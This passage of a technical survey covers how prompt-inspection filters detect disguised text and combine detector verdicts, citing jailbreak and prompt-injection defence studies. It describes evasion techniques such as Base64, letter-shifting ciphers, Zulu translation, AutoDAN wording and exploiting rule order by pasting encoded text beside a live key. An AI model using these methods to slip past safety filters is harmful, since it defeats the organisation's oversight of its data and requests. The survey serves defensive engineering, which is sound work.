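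Wazuh avoids most of these errors by counting a Greek or Cyrillic letter only if it looks like a Latin letter and appears inside a Latin word. Delta and mu don't look like Latin letters, so it ignores them. Russian and Greek prose also passes, although it can flag a short phrase in Greek capitals if every letter looks Latin.

The mixed-script test misses words written entirely in look-alike letters from a single script, such as the Unicode Consortium's example of "scope" in Cyrillic letters. According to the Consortium's standard, flagging every word that could have a look-alike in another script would catch many legitimate strings. A filter can instead apply its look-alike table to a copy of the text and check whether the resulting English word triggers any of the other detectors.

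### Decoding and rescanning

Encodings need a different treatment, because no table of characters can turn Base64 back into readable text. The usual method is a loop:

1. Find stretches of text that might be encoded, and try the decoders that fit.
2. Keep each result that is readable text or a recognisable file.
3. Run the detectors on every new version as well as on the original.
4. Look for further encodings in the new versions, and stop when there is nothing new or the process reaches a limit.

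Encoded stretches can be hard to find because every character in an ordinary English word is also a Base64 character. The share of such characters is therefore informative only for a long stretch without spaces, and even then it isn't conclusive. For example, "internationalization" has 20 letters, a multiple of four, and is valid Base64. It decodes to 15 bytes of nonsense, the first of which can't begin a character in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The decoded result is therefore better evidence than the original characters.

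The engineer's certificate decodes to binary data, not readable text, so step 2 requires software that recognises certificates. The software must check the data's internal structure, because anyone can type a "certificate" header line. If the structure is that of a certificate, the software can lower the prompt's obfuscation score from 0.70.

The detectors should scan every version because each may contain something the others lack. The engineer's prompt has an email address in plain text, which a filter would miss if it scanned only the decoded block. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule layer that decodes seven encodings and runs every pattern on four versions of each input.

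Text can also have several layers of encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments made by AI agents, recommends decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and rescanning at every level. But some text would never stop changing. ROT13, for example, is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it repeatedly switches between the same two versions. The software therefore has to keep track of the versions it has already scanned, usually by storing a hash of each.

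The decoder also needs limits on depth and size. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for analysing malicious scripts, stops after four levels of decoding, caps each decoded item at 4 MB and allows up to 60 matches per decoding method. Those limits are generous for chat. If every item produced 60 more, the fourth level would contain 60⁴, or about 13 million, items. A prompt filter should also limit the total amount of decoded text and the time spent decoding.

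Size limits have to apply to the output of decoding, decompression and normalisation as well as the input. Base64 decoding shrinks text by a quarter, but decompressing a file can make it many times larger. Normalisation can also expand text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, NFKC turns one Arabic character into 18 and can produce up to 11 times as many bytes in UTF-8.

Some text will remain undecoded. *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a tool for finding malicious software packages, reports that the tool's decoding loop sometimes times out or encounters a format it doesn't support, such as compressed Base64. In one malicious package, the tool replaced the unreadable block with a short marker before passing the code to a language model, and the model's malice score rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The code around an unreadable block can evidently be more informative than the block.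 A detector should report such a block as undecoded, because a score of zero would imply that the block had been decoded and nothing was found.

Little direct evidence shows how much decoding helps a language model that screens prompts. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector that decodes suspicious text, keeps both versions, splits the prompt into overlapping pieces and has a model examine each one. It caught 98% of 400 attacks, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2 alone, but took up to three times as long. The test used AutoDAN, a program that searches for stealthy jailbreak wording and doesn't mainly rely on encoding, so the gain may have come from splitting the prompt. The figures for GPT-5.2 alone are also inconsistent, since they include both a false-positive rate of 1.67% and a precision of 100%.

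### Characters per token

A filter can also detect disguised text without knowing which encoding produced it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters that often occur together in their training text. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple letter-shifting cipher, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

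Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and made five disguised versions of each, giving about 120,000 texts in total. They then chose the best threshold for each of four tokenisers. These thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 characters per token and gave accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%. The test worked even on texts of about three tokens, and it needs almost no computation.

These results are less conclusive for a prompt filter than they look. Five sixths of the test prompts were disguised, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. An accuracy of 99.7% means about 360 errors, and if all of them were ordinary prompts flagged as disguised, the false-positive rate would be 1.8%. More importantly, none of the seven source datasets is a collection of code or server logs. A certificate, a minified script or a list of file hashes would probably score like disguised text,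 because tokenisers break these into short pieces too.

Chinese and Arabic cause the same problem because they have few characters per token even when undisguised. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second test with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. It often splits one Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one meaningless character. The decoded tokens are then longer in total than the original text, which never happens with plain or encoded Latin text. For example, the three characters 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens, so the ratio of decoded length to original length is at least 2. This test separates Chinese and Arabic from Base64, but it doesn't show whether someone has disguised the Chinese.

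A prompt that is only partly disguised can have a normal average, so the paper proposes computing the average over a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. It gives one example but no error rate. The error rate matters because a 500-token prompt contains 496 such windows, and each could raise a false alarm. If each window had a 0.1% chance of doing so and the windows were independent, 39% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because the windows overlap and so aren't independent, but a threshold chosen for whole prompts could still be far too sensitive for short windows.

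Characters per token separated disguised prompts from ordinary ones better than perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Unlike the entropy test for credentials, characters per token also reflects which strings are common in language. It is probably most useful for choosing which prompts to decode, rather than which to block.

### DecipherGuard

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), developed with the toll-road company Transurban, provides the clearest measurement of a decoding layer. The layer first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise, it tries every possible shift of the alphabet and keeps the version that looks most like English. Llama Guard 3 then classifies the result.

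They also gave Llama Guard a little extra training on jailbreak prompts. The test applied ten jailbreak techniques, three of which disguise the text, to 1,879 harmful prompts, and also included 2,000 safe prompts from Alpaca. The two middle false-alarm figures below are calculated from a combined score published by Yang and colleagues.

| System | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.13% |
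| With decoding | 76.23% | about 0.1% |
| With extra training | 92.31% | about 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.12% |

Decoding alone raised the share of blocked attacks by almost 19 percentage points. Only three of the ten techniques disguise the text, so the average gain on those three was about 62 points. The full system blocked 98.7% of Base64 prompts, 84.9% of prompts with shifted letters and 76.3% of prompts in Zulu.

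Once the guard had the extra training, decoding added less than two points, but this doesn't show that decoding is unnecessary. The training data contained examples of all ten techniques, including the three disguises, and every example was unsafe. The guard may simply have learned to treat all Base64 as unsafe, in which case it would block the engineer's certificate too. The test can't reveal this error, because all 2,000 safe prompts are in plain English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test harmless encoded or foreign-language prompts. They also didn't test disguises absent from the training data, where a guard that had learned to recognise particular forms would be least reliable.

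Decoding has a practical advantage because it lets the guard judge the content. Once an innocent question in Zulu is translated into English, a guard without the extra training can let it through. However, the prototype sends Zulu prompts to Google for translation, which would defeat the purpose of a filter meant to keep customer data inside the company. Yang and colleagues recommend a local translation model instead.

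## Combining several verdicts into one decision

The support engineer's prompt scored 0.97 for personal data, 0.99 for credentials, 0.70 for obfuscation and 0.12 for a harmful request. The policy engine has to turn these four results into one decision, and the outcome depends on its combining method as well as its rules.

### What a rule contains

A rule is a triple *r* = (*p*, *c*, *a*) of a priority, a condition and an action. It matches when *c* is true for a given prompt and user.

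Raghav and colleagues build each condition from a fact, an operator and a value, such as "credentials score", "at least" and "0.90", and join conditions with "all" or "any". They treat a detector's output as a fact, just like information about the user or the application.

vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that chooses which language model should answer each prompt, allows more complex conditions. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe it, the program computes up to thirteen kinds of signal, including jailbreaks, personal data and the user's role. A condition is a tree of signals joined by AND, OR and NOT, nested to any depth. This is enough to express any yes-or-no policy over the signals. An administrator could list every combination of signals that should trigger the action, join the signals within each combination with AND, and join the combinations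 with OR.

Four yes-or-no verdicts have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a team can check the outcome of every one by hand. Thirteen have 8,192.

Suppose the support engineer's company has these rules:

| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Harmful request at least 0.80 | Deny |
| 90 | Obfuscation at least 0.60 | Review |
| 80 | Credentials at least 0.90 | Deny |
| 50 | Personal data at least 0.90 | Redact |
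| None | No other rule matches | Allow |

The prompt matches the rules with priorities 90, 80 and 50. A higher number means a higher priority here, as it does in Semantic Router. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteBR, a system that routes customer requests at financial institutions, in which the smallest number has the highest priority. Copying rules from one system to the other without renumbering them would therefore reverse their order of priority. When priorities tie, Semantic Router picks the rule that the administrator added first, while RouteBR uses the rules' identifiers.

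### First match

The simplest method is to check the rules in descending order of priority *p* and apply the first one that matches, rule *j*, so the decision is *aⱼ*. For the engineer's prompt, the obfuscation rule matches first and the decision is review. A colleague then receives the prompt with the live key in it, even though a company rule denies live keys.

If the company swaps priorities 90 and 80, the credentials rule comes first and the decision is deny, even though the prompt, scores and actions are the same.

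Under first match with the original rule order, an extra detection can also make the decision more lenient. Without the harmless certificate, the prompt would not have matched the obfuscation rule, and the engine would have denied it. A user could therefore avoid an automatic denial by pasting a block of Base64 next to the key.

First match is still useful because it makes exceptions easy to write. To let developers paste a public test key, the company can add a rule with priority 85 that allows it, just above the rule that denies credentials. But when an "allow" rule matches, the engine skips every rule below it. If the prompt contains both the test key and a customer's email address, the email address goes out unredacted.

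The order of the rules affects the decision only if their actions differ. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks that run in order before an AI agent calls a tool, stopping at the first rejection. Since each check can only reject the call or let it continue, reordering the checks can change the reason the agent receives but not whether the call goes ahead.

### Strictest action wins

The main alternative is to find every matching rule and apply the strictest action among them. With the order allow < redact < review < deny, the engineer's prompt produces review, deny and redact, so the decision is deny regardless of the rules' priorities. An extra detection can never make the decision more lenient.

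For the company's rules, the two methods disagree on only two of the sixteen combinations of verdicts. Both combinations have obfuscation and credentials but no harmful request, and they differ only in whether personal data is present. After the swap, the methods agree on all sixteen, because the priorities then run from the strictest action to the mildest. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security layer for AI agents that builds this ordering into its policy file. The software reads "deny" rules first, then "verify" rules that call for a closer check, then "allow" rules.

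*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) presents a benchmark of 169 attacks that hide instructions in emails, files, web pages and group chats, and a defence for AI agents that applies the strictest action among the matching rules. The defence screens the agent's input with patterns and then checks each tool call against a list of rules, with the order allow < review < block. One rule covers combinations and blocks a network command that is also obfuscated. Taking the strictest action can't produce this by itself, because it never returns anything stricter than the strictest single match. Users can add their own rules to require review or a block, but these can't override a block from the built-in rules.

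The defence reduced the success rate of attacks against an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. On ordinary tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls to review and blocked one. Both results probably make the defence look better than it is, because Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the resources that the attacks target, such as cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings, and many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those rules. The results do show that the strictest-action method need not overwhelm reviewers if the rules are narrow. Prompt filters that use classifiers for harmful requests would probably interrupt people more often, because those classifiers flag many ordinary prompts.

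*MAS-Guard* (2026) uses a similar order for groups of agents, with an extra level between allowing an action and asking the user to confirm it. At that level, the software lets the action proceed but gives the agent feedback so it can correct itself. *MAS-Guard* uses a fixed order to avoid adding another model to make the final decision.

Under the strictest-action method, any detector with a "deny" rule can block a prompt by itself. If one of those detectors is unreliable, moving its rule down the list has no effect, so the company has to raise the detector's threshold or give the rule a milder action.

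### The methods in XACML

Designers of access control systems faced the same problem long before anyone filtered prompts. The standard treatment is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from an industry standards body. XACML is a language for rules about who may do what. A rule that applies returns Permit or Deny. One that doesn't apply returns NotApplicable, and one that fails because of an error returns Indeterminate. The standard defines several procedures, called combining algorithms, for turning these results into one:

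| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| First-applicable | The result of the first rule that applies |
| Deny-overrides | Deny if any rule denies |
| Permit-overrides | Permit if any rule permits |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit if any rule permits, otherwise Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny if any rule denies, otherwise Permit |

The draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps these methods but no longer depends on the XML data format. Both the draft and its predecessor also let users define their own methods.

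XACML has no "redact" result, but it can express redaction as a Permit with an obligation, an operation that the enforcing software must perform along with the decision. If the software doesn't understand the obligation or can't carry it out, it must deny the request, so it would block a prompt that it failed to redact.

Permit-overrides leaks the live key in the engineer's prompt. The personal data rule returns Permit with an obligation to redact, and that Permit overrides the denial from the credentials rule. The model provider receives the prompt with the email address masked but the key intact. The method fails here because permission to send redacted personal data does not imply permission to send a key.

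Permit-overrides can also lose redactions. The engine may stop at the first Permit, and it returns obligations only from rules it has evaluated. If one rule permits a prompt with the names masked and another permits it with the account numbers masked, the engine may mask only one of the two. Deny-overrides doesn't have this problem, because the engine must check every rule for a denial before it can return Permit.

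The choice of method also affects what happens when a detector fails. Suppose the credentials detector times out while the personal data rule returns Permit. Deny-overrides returns Indeterminate because the credentials rule might have denied the prompt. Permit-unless-deny ignores the failure and returns Permit. If a check crashes, the software in *Reason Less, Verify More* likewise lets the tool call proceed, and it records the error. This prevents a bug in a check from blocking legitimate work.

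XACML's most useful idea for prompt inspection may be nesting. A policy combines its rules with one algorithm, and a policy set combines several policies with an algorithm of its own. A company could therefore write one policy per dimension and use first match within each, since the exceptions and the general rule there concern the same kind of content. It could apply the strictest result across the dimensions. The exception for test keys would override the general rule on credentials, but the engine would still redact the customer's email address.

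### Merging scores into one number

Another approach is to merge the scores before applying any rule. The mean of the engineer's four scores is (0.97 + 0.99 + 0.12 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.695. If the company denies prompts that score at least 0.70, this one passes, although one detector's score for a key is close to 1. A prompt containing only a live key would average about 0.25, because the other three scores would be near 0. Adding a fifth detector that scored the engineer's prompt 0 would lower its mean to 0.556.

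Taking the maximum, 0.99, avoids this. Liu and colleagues describe two related methods for Semantic Router, which can choose among matching rules by confidence or by priority. A rule's confidence is the mean over the conditions that the prompt satisfies, and the engine picks the rule with the highest. With the scores above, it would choose the credentials rule at 0.99. But Semantic Router gives every pattern match a confidence of 1.0, so if a pattern had found the email address, the personal data rule would win, and the software would redact the address but send the key. Liu and colleagues recommend confidence for experiments and make priorities the default for production systems, where predictability matters most.

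The second method is fuzzy logic, which applies the condition to the scores themselves. AND takes the lowest score, OR takes the highest, and NOT subtracts the score from 1. Taking the lowest score prevents strong evidence for one part of a condition from making up for weak evidence for another. For example, suppose one rule has three parts joined by AND that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, and another has two that both score 0.80. Averaging ranks the first rule higher, at 0.86, but fuzzy logic ranks it lower because it scores only 0.60.

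Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, uses a formula in which the strongest finding dominates. ResumeShield looks for hidden instructions in job applications that an AI system will screen. It gives each finding a severity weight, sorts the weights so that *w*₁ is the largest, and computes

*r*₁ = *w*₁
*rᵢ* = *rᵢ*₋₁ + ½ *wᵢ* (1 − *rᵢ*₋₁)

Each further finding closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and the factor of ½ halves its effect. A document that scores at least 0.70 counts as malicious, and one that scores at least 0.30 counts as suspicious. If the engineer's four scores were the weights, the calculation would be:

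| Weight added | Running score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9900 |
| 0.97 | 0.9949 |
| 0.70 | 0.9967 |
| 0.12 | 0.9969 |

The formula keeps the key visible, since the result can never fall below the largest weight. Barach also wants to prevent weak signals from adding up to the "malicious" label, because a false alarm harms a real applicant. The formula makes this harder but still possible. Six findings with a weight of 0.3 give a score of 0.69, and a seventh raises it to 0.74, which is enough for the label. Without the factor of ½, four would be enough. A long document with many minor oddities could therefore still be labeled malicious unless the designer caps the contribution of weak findings.

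A single score also discards information the software needs to act. A score of 0.997 doesn't show whether to mask a key or refuse a request. Merging makes more sense within one dimension, as in ResumeShield, because the findings there are evidence about the same question. The rules can then work with one verdict per dimension.

### Whether actions have one order of strictness

The strictest-action method assumes that all the actions can be ranked by strictness. The inspection product described in Wazuh's *Policy model* collects every match, then applies the strictest action in the order Block > Redact > Log, breaking ties by priority. "Log" here means letting the prompt through and recording it. Logging doesn't generally belong in the ranking, though, because the software can write a record whichever action it takes.

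Redaction and review are harder to rank. Review seems stricter because it delays the prompt and may end in refusal. But if the reviewer approves the prompt, the customer's email address goes to the model provider, which redaction would have prevented. Review also shows the address to a colleague. For a malware request, review is clearly stricter because redaction does nothing to stop it. The ranking therefore depends on what the organisation is trying to prevent, although allow is always the mildest action and deny the strictest.

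Suppose the engineer deletes the key and sends the prompt again. It still contains an email address, which matches a redaction rule, and a certificate, which matches a review rule. If the engine picks only one action and ranks review higher, the reviewer sees the address and may release it. If it ranks redaction higher, nobody checks the certificate. The engine should mask the address and then send the masked prompt to the reviewer.

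An engine can support this by returning a decision with several parts instead of one action:

- whether to release, hold or refuse the prompt, with the strictest value winning
- every stretch of text to mask
- whether to write a log record.

XACML has much the same structure, combining a decision with obligations. Wazuh also does part of this by collecting the stretches of text from every matching Redact rule and merging any that overlap. If a rule for names and a rule for addresses both match, Wazuh applies both.

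Some actions don't fit the scale. In Semantic Router, a rule can restrict a sensitive prompt to models on the organisation's premises. This keeps personal data away from an outside provider without masking anything, but if the user is asking for malware, it is no stricter than allowing the prompt.

### Exceptions and defaults

Exceptions are a common source of mistakes. OASIS advises care with negative rules, which apply when some condition is not true. One reason is that they can fail when information is missing. For example, a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk will grant it to everyone if the database of credit risks is offline. A prompt filter can fail the same way if its rule is "allow unless the credentials score is at least 0.90", which lets every key through when the credentials detector returns no score.

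The other is a change in the group the exception covers. In OASIS's example, everyone in an engineering department except the secretaries may change the source code. The department then merges with another whose secretaries are called "administrative assistants", and these assistants gain access that nobody meant to give them. A rule that lets the legal team send contracts unredacted could go wrong in the same way after a reorganisation.

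An engine also needs a default action for prompts that no rule matches. OASIS strongly recommends denying them. It notes that many web servers permit unmatched requests, which is safe only if the rules recognise every way of writing the same thing. For example, a rule written for a plain character can miss the same character written as a code in a web address, and a rule for prompts can miss disguised text in the same way.

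Few prompt filters could deny by default in the simple sense, because most prompts contain nothing that a rule would look for. The working systems choose milder defaults:

| System | When no rule matches |
|---|---|
| LivePI's defence | Allow |
| RouteBR | Allow, through a named final rule |
| Wazuh | Log, unless the administrator changes it |
| *Parallax* | Send to a more thorough check |

Cao and colleagues give RouteBR's final rule an empty condition, so it matches if no other rule has. The log therefore records a rule for every request, including those the engine allows, which is a small improvement over an unexplained "allow".

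A company can go further and make denial by default practical by replacing the final "allow" with a rule that allows a prompt only if all four detectors return scores below their thresholds. The engine would deny or hold any other prompt, so a crashed detector would no longer have the same effect as a clean result.

### Rules that depend on the user or the purpose

Conditions can also test who is asking. RouteBR includes a pair of cases with the same request, conversation and financial product, but different values in a permission field. The software carries out the request in one case and rejects it in the other. No text detector could distinguish the two cases, because the permission field isn't in the text.

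Wazuh's software handles such facts before it inspects any content. Its access rules test the user, device, application, model provider, network and time. They can block the interaction, let it continue to the content rules, or change how strictly the software treats it. One option limits the software to logging, and no content rule can override that limit. In Wazuh's example, an administrator applies this option to a laptop that the company doesn't manage, so the engineer's live key would go through from that laptop but not from a company one. There may be good reasons for this, such as an employer's limited authority over a private device, but it leaves the least controlled machine with the weakest protection. The administrator could instead block unmanaged devices.

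Semantic Router can also vary the thresholds and categories. Liu and colleagues suggest that a public chatbot might use a jailbreak threshold of 0.65, while an internal tool might use 0.90 to reduce false alarms. A medical application might accept people's names but not Social Security numbers, and a public chatbot might accept neither.

Purpose is harder to verify than identity. An organisation can verify who the user is from a login, but anyone can type that a request is for research, so a rule that relied on the user's stated purpose would mainly stop people who hadn't learned what to write. The application that sent the prompt is usually a better guide, because a prompt from the human resources case system is probably about a human resources case.

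### The case for fixed rules

All the methods so far use ordinary code to reach the decision. A model could instead read the written policy and the prompt, then choose an action.

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for enforcing policy in code. The researchers studied language models that draft response plans for security incidents, using 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team. The models chose from five actions, such as isolating a computer from the network or restoring it, and some actions required approval. The researchers chose a rule engine over putting the policy in the model's prompt or having a second model judge each plan, because the engine gives the same result for the same plan, records which rule it applied, and doesn't change when a provider updates a model.

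Their results support the worry about prompts. Adding the same policy text to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. The change for Claude was 1.12 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.8 usually counts as large. A rise from 25% to 78%, for example, would give that value. The models were fairly steady across three runs with the same setup, with overall violation rates between 87.0% and 87.5%. The bigger risk is therefore that a policy text that works with one model fails with another.

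The rule engine removed 466 actions that lacked approval, and the plans still contained just as many of the steps that human analysts had taken. This result was partly guaranteed, because the analysts' plans never include restoring a computer, one of the two actions that needed approval. The incidents triggered only two of the four rules, both about approval.

Fixed rules also run quickly. Liu and colleagues estimate that evaluating up to 50 rules with 10 conditions each takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the detectors' running time. With four yes-or-no verdicts, an auditor can read the outcome of all sixteen combinations before anyone uses the system, whereas no comparable list exists for a model that reads prompts directly.

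### The case for a model that reads the policy

*AgentTrust* (2026) takes the opposing view that fixed rules can't make the distinctions that matter. It argues that a rule fires on a surface pattern, but a harmless action and a malicious one may look alike and differ only in destination, scope or content. A command that uploads usage statistics can be almost the same line of code as one that uploads stolen files. The paper argues that more rules won't solve this because the problem lies in the kind of evidence that rules use.

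Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, built a system that relies mostly on a model for the decision. One model extracts the security rules from an application's design documents. After engineers review the rules, the system turns them into a prompt with examples. A second model uses that prompt to classify the user's message as inside or outside the application's permitted uses, and gives a reason. Code then maps the classification to an action, by default allow or block.

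A human resources example shows the appeal of using a model. The model should allow "Update my address on Workday" but block a message that states an actual street address. It should also allow a message containing `sample@gmail.com`, which a pattern for email addresses would flag, because that address doesn't identify anyone.

Measured performance is much weaker than the examples suggest. Kholkar and Ahuja tested 100 messages for a human resources application and 100 for a security operations one. GPT-4o classified 73% and 70% of them correctly, respectively. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, classified 66% correctly on both. Gemma-1B got 40% and 42% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Extracting the rules was harder. The best model, o1, found 53% of the human resources rules that security engineers had written and 19% of the security operations rules.

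Kholkar and Ahuja argue that 70% to 73% accuracy is useful for a first line of defence that sends ambiguous cases to people. But an error rate of 27% to 30% is high for a filter that blocks automatically, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors were false alarms. All these models are now old, and current ones would very likely do better.

Cao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison on 200 synthetic customer-service cases. RouteBR, in which a model identified the request and code applied the rules, chose the right outcome in 97.5% of cases. A model that received the same rules and did both jobs scored 95.5%. The difference is four cases, too few to rule out chance. A model without the rules scored only 41.0%, even though it identified the requested service correctly in 94.0% of cases.

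A model given explicit rules and clear facts can apply the rules almost as well as code can. Kholkar and Ahuja's models had to judge from the text alone whether a message fell under the policy. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reaching the right verdict is harder than applying the rules to it.

A fixed rule can test the verdict of a classifier or a language model instead of a surface pattern, which is why Raghav and colleagues' engine accepts model-based detectors. This weakens the argument in *AgentTrust* and limits what *SOCpilot* can show about prompts. The rules in *SOCpilot* test whether a named action appears in a list, which code can establish with certainty. A prompt filter's rules test scores that may be wrong, and a rule engine repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct decisions.

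Most organisations are better off using models as detectors and code to combine their verdicts. A model that reads the whole policy can still help with prompts that the rules send to review, because it can consider details that the rules' conditions leave out. The engine can let the model recommend a stricter action but not cancel a denial, just as users' own rules in LivePI's defence can't override a built-in block. A prompt that manipulates the model into a lenient verdict then can't loosen the engine's decision.

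## Conflicts between rules that depend on uncertain scores

A rule engine always gives the same decision for the same scores, but its rules can still contradict one another. Network firewalls, which also use first match, have the same problem. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, defined the ways in which firewall rules can interfere with each other. Four of them apply directly to prompts:

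| Type | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Redact if personal data is at least 0.50 | Deny if personal data is at least 0.90 | The later rule never applies |
| Redundancy | Deny if credentials are at least 0.90 | Deny if credentials are at least 0.90 and the user is a contractor | Deleting the later rule changes nothing |
| Correlation | Review if obfuscation is at least 0.60 | Deny if credentials are at least 0.90 | The order decides what happens to prompts with both |
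| Generalisation | Allow if credentials are at least 0.90 and the key is a test key | Deny if credentials are at least 0.90 | The earlier rule is an exception to the later one |

Shadowing and redundancy count as errors. The other two are only warnings, because the administrator may have intended them. Generalisation, for example, is the normal way to write an exception.

Even experts make these mistakes. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules for a given policy, which took about 40 rules on average. Experts created about 8 anomalies per 100 rules, intermediate administrators about 13 and beginners about 27.

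Comparing rules in pairs misses some errors. Suppose one rule denies prompts containing credentials if they come from employees, a second does the same for contractors, and a third redacts credentials in anyone's prompts. Neither of the first two rules alone covers every case of the third, but if every user is an employee or a contractor, the third never applies.

Newer tools check the whole set of rules at once. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes Cedar, a language for writing rules about what AI agents may do with their tools. Cedar's analysis software turns each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for contradictions. In Cedar, "forbid" overrides "permit" regardless of order. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, the software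 reports that the first rule has no effect.

The software can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an administrator narrows the exception to orders of more than 200. The new version allows an order of 73 that the old one would have blocked, even though the extra condition looks stricter. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, an administrator can have the service reject any new rule that produces a finding.

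### When conditions are scores

Tools like these can handle several thresholds on one detector, since any score of at least 0.90 is also at least 0.50. They are much less useful when rules depend on different detectors, because logic alone doesn't rule out any combination of scores. The support engineer's company has four detection rules, each using a different detector. A checker would report a correlation for five of the six pairs, all except the one in which both rules deny. The administrator still wouldn't know which overlaps occur in real prompts, or whether the engine makes the wrong choice when they do.

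*Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the language that administrators use to write rules for vLLM Semantic Router. In one example, a user asks about the probability of quantum tunnelling through a barrier. A classifier scores the question 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, so both scores exceed their thresholds of 0.5. The mathematics rule has higher priority, so under first match the router sends the question to the mathematics model, even though science scored far higher.

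Applying the wrong rule in a router probably leads to a worse answer, but in a filter it could cause a leak. Suppose a company keeps finance prompts on its own servers and lets marketing prompts go to an outside provider. A draft press release about unpublished results might score 0.52 for marketing and 0.89 for finance. If the marketing rule has priority, the draft goes to the outside provider.

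Liu and colleagues add three kinds of conflict to the firewall list:

- A probable conflict exists when two detectors co-fire, meaning that the same prompt passes both thresholds, on a non-trivial share of real prompts.
- Soft shadowing exists when the higher-priority rule usually wins, even if the other rule's detector gives a much higher score.
- A calibration conflict exists when two categories have no listed topics in common, but the classifier detects both in prompts near the boundary between them.

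These kinds can overlap, and the tunnelling question is an example of the last two. The paper doesn't measure how common any of them is or define a "non-trivial" share.

The example also requires a classifier that scores each topic separately, because the two scores in the example add up to 1.41. Many topic classifiers instead use softmax, which produces scores that add up to 1, so two topics could never both pass a threshold of 0.5.

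### What software can check before release

Liu and colleagues divide detectors into three levels according to how well software can find conflicts between them in advance.

The first level contains exact conditions, such as whether a keyword is present or a user belongs to a group. Here a program called a SAT solver can check whether any combination of facts satisfies two rules at once. If none does, the rules can't conflict.

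The second level contains detectors based on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere, with texts of similar meaning close together. Each category has a centre, and the detector's score is the cosine similarity between the prompt and that centre. The score is 1 if the two points coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Prompts that pass a threshold *t* lie within a circular cap around the centre, and the angle from the centre to the edge of the cap is arccos *t*.

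Two caps overlap if the angle between their centres is less than the sum of these two angles. In terms of cosine similarity, the condition is

*cos*(centre 1, centre 2) > *t*₁*t*₂ − √(1 − *t*₁²) √(1 − *t*₂²)

With both thresholds at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. The regions therefore overlap whenever the centres' similarity exceeds 0.28. Other thresholds give different limits:

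| Both thresholds | Regions overlap if the centres' similarity exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |

Two related topics whose centres have a similarity of 0.7 would overlap even with thresholds of 0.9. Raising the thresholds to 0.95 would separate them, but the detectors would then miss any prompt that wasn't very close to a centre.

In real configurations, a detector can use more than one phrase. In an example from vLLM (2026), which describes the router's June release, a support detector compares each prompt with "installation guide" and "troubleshooting steps" and takes the higher similarity. Its region therefore consists of two caps, so checking it against another detector with two phrases requires four comparisons.

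This test is conclusive only when the caps don't overlap, because then no prompt can match both rules. If they do overlap, some point on the sphere would pass both thresholds, but there may be no real text in that region. Liu and colleagues define probable conflicts by the share of real inputs that trigger both detectors. That share can't be determined from the positions of the centres, so their theorem goes too far in treating these conflicts as decidable from the geometry alone.

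The third level contains classifiers, including most detectors of personal data, jailbreaks and topics. Their regions have no simple shape, and Liu and colleagues call calibration conflicts between them "undecidable" without knowledge of the inputs.

### Whether classifier conflicts are undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. The paper claims undecidability for classifiers, but its proof sketch doesn't show it. The sketch also combines two questions, whether any prompt triggers both detectors and how often real prompts trigger both.

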